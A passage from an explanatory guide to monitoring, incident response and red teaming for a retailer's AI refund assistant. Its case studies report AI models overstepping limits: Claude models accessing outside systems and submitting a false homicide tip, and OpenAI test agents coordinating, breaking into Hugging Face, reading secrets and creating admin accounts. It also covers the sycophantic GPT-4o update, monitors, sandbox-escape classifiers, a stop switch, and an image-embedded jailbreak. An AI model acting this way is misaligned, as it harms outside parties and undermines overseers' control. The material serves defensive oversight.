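If the checked replies happen to contain fewer flags than usual, the estimate goes up a little. The weight λ is small when the judge is poor, which limits the harm to the estimate. With the retailer's figures, the margin would shrink from 0.31 points to about 0.27, a modest gain that requires nothing extra if the judge is already running.

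### Biases that survive the correction

The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rate on every kind of answer. Research on judges gives several reasons to doubt this.

Model judges react to the length of a reply. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how judges and people rated the wordiness of replies. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words, against 0.44 for people, who evidently also considered whether the words were useful. Averaging several judges, a common defence, doesn't remove a bias they all share.

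Judge models also react to the order of the answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four judges the same 1,200 pairs of answers in both orders and made them pick a winner. The steadiest judge, GPT-OSS-120b, chose the same position both times in 24% of pairs, so swapping the answers changed the winner. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. When the retailer uses a judge to decide which of two versions of its assistant writes better replies, it should run every pair in both orders and count only the consistent verdicts. A judge that grades one reply at a time doesn't have this problem.

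It is less clear whether judges favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several findings that they do, but warns that a simple comparison can confuse bias with quality, since the family's answers may really be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge that picks its own wrong answer may simply have got a hard question wrong. It proposes comparing how often this happens with how often the judge picks an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counting only the excess as self-preference. Using a judge from a different provider is an easy precaution for the retailer, but the retailer still has to measure that judge's errors.

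LLM judges pose the most serious problem for a deployer when it changes models, because a judge's error rates can differ between the old model and the new one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points, and the true difference lay well outside the confidence interval. PPI++, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead to about 15 points.

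Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, a number that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For the retailer's judge it is 0.78. On the biology questions, it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, low enough to give anyone who checked reason to distrust the judge's scores. If the retailer replaces its model in March, it can't assume that the judge's error rates from January still apply. Staff need to check a new sample of replies before using the judge's scores to claim that the new model is better.

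### 2,400 conversations without a failure

For the limit on wrong refunds, then, the retailer needs people to check a random sample. The bound used earlier for leaked addresses, 3/*n*, also gives the size of the sample. For it to equal 0.125%, *n* must be:

3 ÷ 0.00125 = 2,400 conversations

If staff check 2,400 randomly selected conversations and find no failures, the retailer can put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.125%. At three minutes per conversation, this takes 120 hours. Reviewers need permission to read the text, so the retailer opens a case number for each sample.

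A good system will usually fail this test. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, which is within the limit, a sample of 2,400 conversations contains 2.4 failures on average, and the chance of finding none is 9%. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 0.2%. The retailer would then have to check about 3,800 conversations, with no second failure, to show that the system is within the limit.

Checking only refunds works much better than checking random conversations, because the fault can occur only when the assistant issues a refund. The assistant issues 20,000 refunds a month, so the limit of 250 wrong ones is 1.25%. Finding no fault in 240 random refunds therefore gives the same assurance as finding none in 2,400 random conversations. If staff check 2,400 refunds instead and the assistant is exactly at its limit, they will find about 30 wrong ones and can estimate the monthly total at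 between 160 and 340. That range is wide, but it is narrow enough to detect a month with 500 wrong refunds.

Checking some groups more than others distorts the overall rate unless staff weight the results. Suppose they check 1,000 of the 20,000 refund conversations and 1,000 of the other 180,000 for misstated policy. Each conversation in the first group stands for 20 and each in the second for 180. If they find 12 faults in the first group and 8 in the second:

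(12 × 20 + 8 × 180) ÷ 200,000 = 0.84%

Pinterest uses weighted sampling on a large scale. Software scores each item for risk, and Pinterest samples high-scoring items more often, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. For the same number of labels, its samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone.

### Drift and its causes

A sample shows how the assistant behaved in the month when staff took it, and the assistant may behave differently the next month. Some causes of this drift are familiar, such as gift returns in January or a rushed edit to the instructions. The standard for a correct answer can also change while the assistant stays the same, as when a new returns policy makes a previously correct answer wrong. The judge can drift as well, since it is a rented model too. If its provider updates it, the flag rate may jump even though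 the assistant has not changed.

Providers sometimes change models without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) for over four months. Once an hour they sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave its most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared each 24 hours of readings with the previous 24 and looked for unusually large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three of the changes involved models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a suspected change.

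No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two said they couldn't share details and two never replied. But in tests on deliberately altered models, the method detected changes as small as one extra training step. It would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices. Its main limit is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return the probabilities it needs. It also can't show whether a change was harmful, so an alert should lead to a fuller test.

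To compare two versions of a model, the retailer can keep a fixed set of requests and run them through both. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as the share of requests on which the two versions produce different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. If 30 of 1,000 requests change outcome, the drift is 3%, and staff can read those 30. They should first run the old version twice, because random variation alone might change the outcome of 25 requests.

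The statistic misses changes within an outcome, as *RADE* points out. An assistant that starts refunding €45 instead of €60 has still chosen "refund", so the retailer needs to compare amounts too. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes using such tests as a gate, where software blocks a new model that fails them until somebody has reviewed it. This works for updates the retailer chooses to install, but the retailer can only detect silent updates afterwards, by running the tests every day.

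### Is the rise real?

Fixed requests don't cover new kinds of customer, so the retailer also has to compare live samples from week to week. If reviewers find misstated policy in 1.2% of sampled replies one week and 1.8% the next, the rate has risen by half, but the difference could be due to chance.

The usual test divides the difference by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce:

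z = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) ÷ √(2 × *p̄* × (1 − *p̄*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates and *n* is the number of conversations checked each week. If nothing has changed, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

| Conversations a week | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.38 points | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.24 points | 2.5 |

The rise is clear in a sample of 5,000 conversations but not in one of 2,000. Even with 5,000, the retailer would miss a true rise of this size about three times in ten, and checking that many takes 250 hours a week, the work of six full-time reviewers. The retailer could instead keep checking 2,000 a week and wait for more data. If the higher rate persists, comparing two weeks with the previous two gives a z-score of about 2.2.

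The judge is more useful for detecting a change in the rate than for measuring the rate itself. Its false alarms largely cancel out because they are present in both weeks, but they still make the change look smaller, so a true rise from 1.2% to 1.8% appears as a rise in flags from 2.9% to 3.4%. However, the judge can process all 46,000 conversations in a week, and with that many the rise has a z-score of about 4.

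They cancel only if the judge's accuracy hasn't changed. The retailer can check this by having the judge grade the same 500 old conversations every week. If the results change, the judge has drifted. Similarly, when an alert fires at Pinterest, the system labels the same items again and experts review the ones that influenced the result most before anyone accepts the rise as real. Dobi and colleagues also report that in many categories, day-to-day swings come less from sampling than from unclear rules and changing topics, which a larger sample doesn't fix.

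Tracking more signals also produces more false alarms. A 5% threshold on one weekly signal produces two or three a year. With 20 signals there would be about one a week, and staff would soon stop reading the alarms. The retailer should keep the list of signals short, or use a stricter threshold for those that don't involve money or safety.

### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In August 2025, a routing bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It was one of three faults that Anthropic had to tell apart. The company normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and a first release to a small group of users, but these did not catch the faults.

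| 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing bug begins, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 25–26 August | A wrong setting starts to corrupt some output; separately, new code for choosing words exposes an old compiler bug |
| 29 August | A load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | The routing bug reaches 16% in its worst hour |
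| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the wrong setting |
| 4 September | It fixes the routing and withdraws the new code for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | It withdraws the code for Opus 3, after users report problems there too |
| 17 September | It closes the incident and publishes its account |

The compiler bug had been there since at least December 2024, when engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most likely word and added a workaround. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper fault it had been hiding. That fault came and went depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

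User reports were the best signal, but they conflicted. Routing was "sticky", so a person who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it and keep getting poor answers, while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud service, less than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted. The engineers saw complaints jump on 29 August but didn't connect them with a routine load-balancing change made the same day.

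A hypothetical example shows why an average hid the problem. Suppose 5% of answers are normally poor, but 20% are poor on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises only to 5.12%, and detecting that reliably would take about 500,000 graded answers from each period, before and after the misrouting began. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 7.4%, and about 1,600 from each would be enough. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would have revealed the difference with about 80 answers from each. The retailer can't see its provider's servers, but it can split its own results by instruction version, product type and document edition, which would have made the outdated returns policy much easier to find.

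Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed the investigation. Engineers couldn't read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. The retailer's access limits have the same drawback. They are probably still worth keeping, but the drawback is a good reason to make bad replies easy to report.

Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and said it would run them continuously on the live service. It added tests for unexpected characters and said it would build tools to investigate user reports without weakening privacy.

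Half a year later, Anthropic still missed the problem with the three changes to its coding products, and its evaluations didn't reproduce it at first. InfoQ (2026) lists the reasons: staff were using different versions from the public, one bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow to catch a 3% drop. A live evaluation covers only the situations people include in it. The company has since promised to have more staff use the public version and to put every change to the standing instructions through broader tests and a gradual release.

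One user, Stella Laurenzo, did find the decline in her own records. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify all her claims, but the symptoms match closely. She needed only traces of what the model had done, not access to the model itself. The retailer could similarly count policy searches per refund. If the average fell from 1.4 to 0.9, somebody should investigate, even if every reply still read well.

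### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

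OpenAI's response took days, whereas Anthropic's routing bug had lasted a month. The OpenAI fault was easier to see because it affected everyone at once and changed the tone of ordinary conversations. OpenAI regrets the decision to release at all, because it had a warning beforehand.

The new version did well in automated evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares the results. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release had said that it "felt" slightly off, but nobody had formally flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had research under way on related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the new version because of the good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' concerns.

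OpenAI's A/B tests include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the signals that trained the model. This made the results less reliable, because a model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI also believes that training on the ratings helped to weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

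The same thing could easily happen to a refund assistant. Suppose the retailer adjusts the assistant's instructions each month to raise customer satisfaction. An assistant that grants a refund whenever a customer insists will score very well, complaints will fall, and wrong refunds will rise. Because staff are tuning the assistant to raise satisfaction, they can't also use satisfaction to check it. A better check is to take 500 requests that the refund policy clearly rules out, send each one politely and then again with an angry follow-up message, and compare how often the assistant pays. The policy is the same in both cases, so any difference comes from the pressure.

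OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when it had to judge them without measurements. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce even subtle changes. It had said little about this update because it expected people would barely notice it.

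Giving weight to a tester's hunch is hard because testers will often be uneasy about updates that turn out fine. The retailer could let any experienced member of its service team delay a new version of the assistant for two days while staff read 200 of its replies, looking for the problem that person suspects. Each review would take about ten hours of reading, and staff would find nothing in most of them.

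## How incidents are detected and contained

Monitoring can only show the retailer that something may be wrong with its refund assistant. Someone then has to work out whether there is a problem, stop the damage and help the affected customers, often at a weekend and with incomplete information.

### Anomalies, alerts, near misses and incidents

An anomaly is a departure from the usual pattern, such as twice as many toaster refunds as last week. Many anomalies are harmless, and these refunds may have doubled only because the manufacturer recalled a toaster. An alert is a message that software sends to a person when a signal crosses a threshold. If nobody has set a threshold for a signal, even a large anomaly in it produces no alert.

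A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, because another control caught it or the organisation was lucky. Suppose the assistant tries to refund €180 to the wrong customer, and the payment service rejects the refund because the card doesn't match the order. The retailer's definition of an incident covers control failures that could have caused harm as well as harm itself, so near misses count. This makes more work for staff, but a near miss can reveal the same fault as a loss, without the harm.

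### One bad weekend, step by step

At 18:00 on a Friday, the retailer releases a new version of its order look-up. When a customer gives no order number, the new version sometimes returns the order of another customer with the same surname. At 09:20 on Saturday, a man writes to ask why he has received a refund for somebody else's drill.

The time to detect, from the start of a failure until the organisation notices it, is 15 hours and 20 minutes.

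**Triage** means judging how serious a problem is, usually before anyone knows the cause. The person on duty asks whether the fault is still happening, how much harm it could do by the evening and whether it exposes personal data. Because customers may be seeing each other's orders, she rings the head of customer service, who is responsible for the assistant's limits, without waiting to find the bug.

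**Withdrawing permissions.** At 09:50 the owner switches off refunds and order look-ups, but the assistant can still explain the returns policy. The switch has to be in the payment service and the order database because a model may not follow a new instruction to stop, and ongoing conversations may still use the old instructions. Staff then request a refund from a test account to check that the switch worked.

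Before anyone repairs the look-up, staff save the faulty version, the assistant's instructions and all traces since Friday, and suspend deletion of the conversations involved. Engineers in a hurry tend to restart and reinstall software, which can destroy evidence.

**Searching for other cases.** The assistant has held about 4,400 conversations since the release. The traces record who was asking and which order the look-up returned, so staff can find the conversations where the order belonged to a different account. Suppose there are 130. Some are harmless, such as those with people returning gifts, and reading them all takes six to seven hours. Staff find 31 conversations in which the assistant described a stranger's order, and nine refunds to the wrong person, worth €410. Searching only for complaints would have missed the people who didn't notice the error. Staff should also search the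 weeks before Friday, since the release may have worsened an older fault.

Staff can start the repair by putting back the previous version of the look-up, which takes minutes, and leave the search for the bug until Monday. They rerun the 130 requests before restoring any permissions. They restore permission for look-ups first, then for refunds a day later, with a lower cap.

The retailer immediately notifies the nine customers whose money went elsewhere. It should also tell the people whose orders the assistant described, because an order can reveal an illness. Under the GDPR, the retailer must report a breach of personal data to the privacy authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. The 72 hours end on Tuesday morning, probably before the engineers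 have finished, but the law lets the retailer send details in stages.

A week or two later, staff and someone from outside the team review why the fault lasted almost 16 hours. Nobody had set a threshold for mismatched accounts, and the retailer had released the change on a Friday evening, when few people were watching. Blaming whoever wrote the look-up therefore wouldn't help much. The reviewers give each remedy an owner and a due date, and the case becomes a test for later versions.

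### What a stop leaves behind

Switching off refunds at 09:50 may have prevented a tenth wrong refund, but it did nothing about the first nine.

A model's output is only text until a tool acts on it. After that, the effects are in other systems, such as money in a bank account or an email in somebody's inbox. Some effects happen later. For example, if the assistant has booked a courier for Monday, the courier will come unless somebody cancels the booking.

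Stopping an assistant at the wrong moment can also do harm. If it stops after cancelling an order but before refunding the customer, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The software should therefore finish or reverse the action in progress before stopping.

The retailer can make some actions reversible by delaying them. Card refunds often take days to arrive anyway, so holding each one for two hours barely inconveniences customers, and staff can then cancel every refund issued in the two hours before a stop. On that Saturday, staff could have cancelled at most the refunds issued after 07:50. No hold would have helped with the 31 disclosures, because customers could read them in seconds.

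### Anthropic's search for past incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which staff believed Claude could have had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, the company found more transcripts in which Claude had internet access. The earlier search had missed these, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

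Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A search that misses half of all incidents would still have a 6% chance (0.5^4) of finding all four, and the designers of the actual search already knew what these four looked like. The retailer can test its own searches better by planting 50 invented cases in a copy of its records and counting how many each search finds.

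A month later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts a set of milder cases into four groups. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

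On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia through a police form, claiming to have seen someone near the scene. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

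A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of prohibitions, as long as software enforces it, because it also blocks actions that nobody thought to prohibit. The retailer's assistant can call only the tools that the retailer has connected, whereas a general web browser would let an assistant take actions that nobody had listed.

The tip ended up marked as spam, and the police did not pass it on for investigation. By the retailer's definitions this was a near miss, although the control that worked was the police's, not Anthropic's. The police were angrier than the word "minimal" suggests. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they said such "cases involve real victims, grieving families" and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It would help to know whether most of the delay came before or after Anthropic found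 the transcript, since the first would call for better monitoring and the second for a better reporting procedure.

Anthropic had already added one automatic control by then. At the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into types) that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is the best time to intervene because there is nothing to undo. But the classifier might well have let the tip to the police through, because the model that sent it was supposed to have web access. In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

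### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, agents running on its models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, gives the dates of the warnings and the company's response.

| 2026 | Warning or response |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and some forbidden internet access |
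| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have administrator access to an internal service. They take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
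| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings, and OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
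| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames the response, and the dates support that. Staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were exchanging messages, but OpenAI admits that this was still not apparent on 5 and 6 July to the leaders in charge of detection and response. The responders needed a rule requiring them to tell someone with the authority to stop the tests. Better sensors would not have fixed the problem, because the responders already knew about the messages.

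OpenAI already had procedures under which automated monitoring, employees or users could flag an incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. After the break-in, the company promised to define which behaviour, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, requires escalation at each level of severity. It also promised to specify which teams must take part and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The retailer needs a one-page plan that covers the same points and includes telephone numbers.

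On 19 July, the shutdown began 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Responders later had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The retailer should list every place where its assistant runs, including demonstration copies, so that it can stop all of them in an incident.

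In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central switch for the company's research systems that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the switch works. A monitoring model reads the working model's reasoning and actions and, depending on the risk, raises an alert or pauses the job. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the software refuses the job's next request for model output. This can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request, a design known as "fail closed".

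OpenAI's wider account of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The 35 seconds start only after a person decides to stop the job or a monitor triggers a stop. On 27 June staff decided that the test could continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. The automatic pauses matter more, because they don't depend on a tired person recognising something new. Control Room cuts off only the model's output, so a program that an agent has already started on another machine could presumably keep running.

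### The internal AI tool in the Binance theft

A deployer can also lose money through an AI tool that customers never use. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance said the hackers used a fake job interview, an employee's compromised computer and an internal AI tool (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*). *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they reached engineers' computers through a tampered advertising tool, apparently the same AI tool.

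The Binance breach began in June and spread through September and October. The theft itself took minutes, so even a perfect stop button would have helped only if someone had pressed it almost at once. Binance's real chance to prevent the loss was to notice the intruders during the roughly four months before it. Afterwards, Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*).

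The retailer put the tool that drafts replies for staff in its middle risk tier because a person checks every draft. The Binance case suggests this tier may be too low. If the tool runs on the computers of people who can approve refunds, a thief who tampers with it may gain those people's permissions, which are much wider than the assistant's. When rating a tool, the retailer should consider what an intruder could reach through it as well as what the tool itself is allowed to do. The retailer also needs to be able to remove the tool from every computer quickly and replace the passwords of everyone who used it.

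### Incident duties in the AI Act

Articles 26(5) and 73 of the EU's AI Act set out what companies must do about incidents involving high-risk systems. They would cover a rented model that assesses the creditworthiness of customers who want to pay in instalments, but not the refund assistant.

Article 26(5) applies to deployers, so the retailer would have to monitor the credit model according to the provider's instructions. If it had reason to think that using the model as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products).

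A "serious incident" adds a stricter duty. The Act defines it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If the retailer found that the credit model was unlawfully refusing people because of their ethnic origin, it would have to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. A near miss causes no harm, so it isn't a serious incident, but it may well be a reason to suspend use.

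Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies mainly to providers, although a deployer that can't reach the provider must report instead. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

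On a plain reading, a deployer's delay leaves the provider less time to report. If the retailer noticed the discrimination on day 0 and told the provider on day 12, the provider would have three days left. But none of these deadlines starts until a company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one can still report it on time, and only the duty to monitor gives a deployer a legal reason to look for incidents.

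Article 73 also restricts repairs. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It can switch the system off, but it should save an unaltered copy before changing anything.

In practice these duties will begin to matter on the postponed dates for high-risk systems, which for the credit model means December 2027.

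### When software should stop the system by itself

An automatic stop can act within seconds, at any hour, but it will sometimes act for nothing. It is worth having if

*p* × loss prevented > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false stop

where *p* is the share of alarms that are real. The stop therefore breaks even when *p* equals the cost of a false stop divided by the sum of that cost and the loss prevented.

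A thief can exploit early refunds, which the assistant pays before the goods come back. If the theft takes two days to detect and stop, the retailer can lose €4,000 under the daily cap. Suppose software raises an alarm and pauses early refunds after the sixth within an hour. A thief who takes €200 each time then gets €1,200, so the pause prevents a loss of €2,800. Suppose also that the assistant normally pays 30 early refunds a day, a person needs two hours to check an alarm, and each customer kept waiting costs the retailer €2 in staff time and goodwill.

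| What the software switches off | Customers who wait | Cost of a false stop | Share of alarms that must be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early refunds | 2 or 3 | €5 | 0.2% |
| All refunds | 56 | €112 | 4% |
| The whole assistant | 556 | €1,112 | 28% |

If early refunds arrive at random, at an average of 1.25 an hour, six or more will fall in the same hour about 1.3 times a month. With one real theft a year, about one alarm in 17 (6%) is real. Those odds easily justify switching off early refunds and just about justify switching off all refunds, but not switching off the assistant. Real refunds are less evenly spread than this, particularly after Christmas, so false alarms will be more common. Raising the threshold to eight refunds would cut false alarms to about one every two years, but would let the thief take another €400.

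A patient thief can stay below either threshold and take the full €2,000 a day, so the stop can only supplement the cap.

A single suspicious refund needs an even smaller response, which is to hold only that refund until a person has checked it. The judge model described earlier catches 80% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. If it reads only the 20,000 refunds a month, 250 of them wrong, it flags 200 wrong refunds and 395 sound ones. Checking all 595 would cost €1,190 at €2 each and could save €8,000. The judge would have to read each case before payment, which adds a few seconds, and 13 honest customers a day would wait for a member of staff. If every flag stopped the whole refund tool, the tool would hardly ever be on, because there would be 20 flags a day and each check would take two hours.

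Switching off the whole assistant would also leave a customer who reports a smoking battery at midnight without an answer, a drawback the table omits. The retailer therefore needs a fixed message that works without the model and gives safety advice and an emergency number. Attackers may also trigger stops to annoy a competitor's customers, which is another reason to keep each stop narrow.

OpenAI's possible losses are larger and harder to estimate. A false stop wastes some computing time and a researcher's afternoon, while failing to stop a dangerous action could lead to another break-in, so OpenAI should accept many false alarms. It ran its products' automatic reviewer on a set of records from the Hugging Face incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This suggests that the reviewer is sensitive to such behaviour, but the published evidence doesn't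 show how often it would also interrupt harmless work. If that happens several times a day, researchers will ask for exceptions, and some of their requests will be reasonable.

Restarting a system deserves more caution than stopping it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after finding the compromised service, and agents were back on the internet the next day because the repairs had fixed only the faults that responders knew about. The retailer's software should be able to withdraw a permission but not restore one. The owner should restore it only after seeing a written explanation of what went wrong and the result of a test that reproduces it. If nobody can explain the alarm, early refunds can stay off for another day at a cost of about €60.

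## What red teaming tests and what its results mean

Monitoring covers only what customers have already done, so even a very large sample of conversations won't contain a trick that nobody has yet tried on the refund assistant. To find the trick before a thief does, the retailer has to ask people to attack the assistant.

### Red teaming and the tests it resembles

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its faults. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveys how AI companies and researchers use the term and finds that its meaning is still unsettled. People often confuse red teaming with four other activities, so it helps to compare them.

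| Activity | Question | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Can somebody cause this harm, by any route? | Testers pose as dishonest customers and try to get money they aren't owed |
| Penetration testing | Can an attacker break into these computers or programs? | Specialists try to reach the payment service from the internet |
| Benchmark evaluation | How often is the system right on a fixed set of cases? | The assistant answers 500 written requests with known answers |
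| Audit | Does the organisation follow the rules? | An auditor checks that every refund has an audit record |
| Bug bounty | Can outsiders find faults that insiders missed? | The retailer pays the first person to report each new fault |

A benchmark makes it easy to compare two models, but it measures only the harms that its designers thought of. Red teaming can reveal harms they missed, though it takes more work.

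A bug bounty can attract far more people than a company could hire. OpenAI raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). But the company pays only for faults and usually can't see how long people searched without finding any, so a month without reports may mean that the system is sound or that nobody looked.

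### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes over 80 exercises that the team had carried out on more than 100 products by October 2024.

The team describes each exercise in the same terms: the system, the "actor" the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness those techniques exploit, and the impact. The testers start planning from the impact, deciding what harm the product's abilities and use could cause, and then work backwards to the ways of causing it. Starting with a list of attacks would make it easier to find faults that don't matter.

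The actor that a red team simulates can be an ordinary user. In one exercise, testers played people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's gender, generated 50 images per prompt and labelled the genders by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it.

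Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. One model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions were written in an image. Another product had a fault unrelated to language models, an outdated video component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems.

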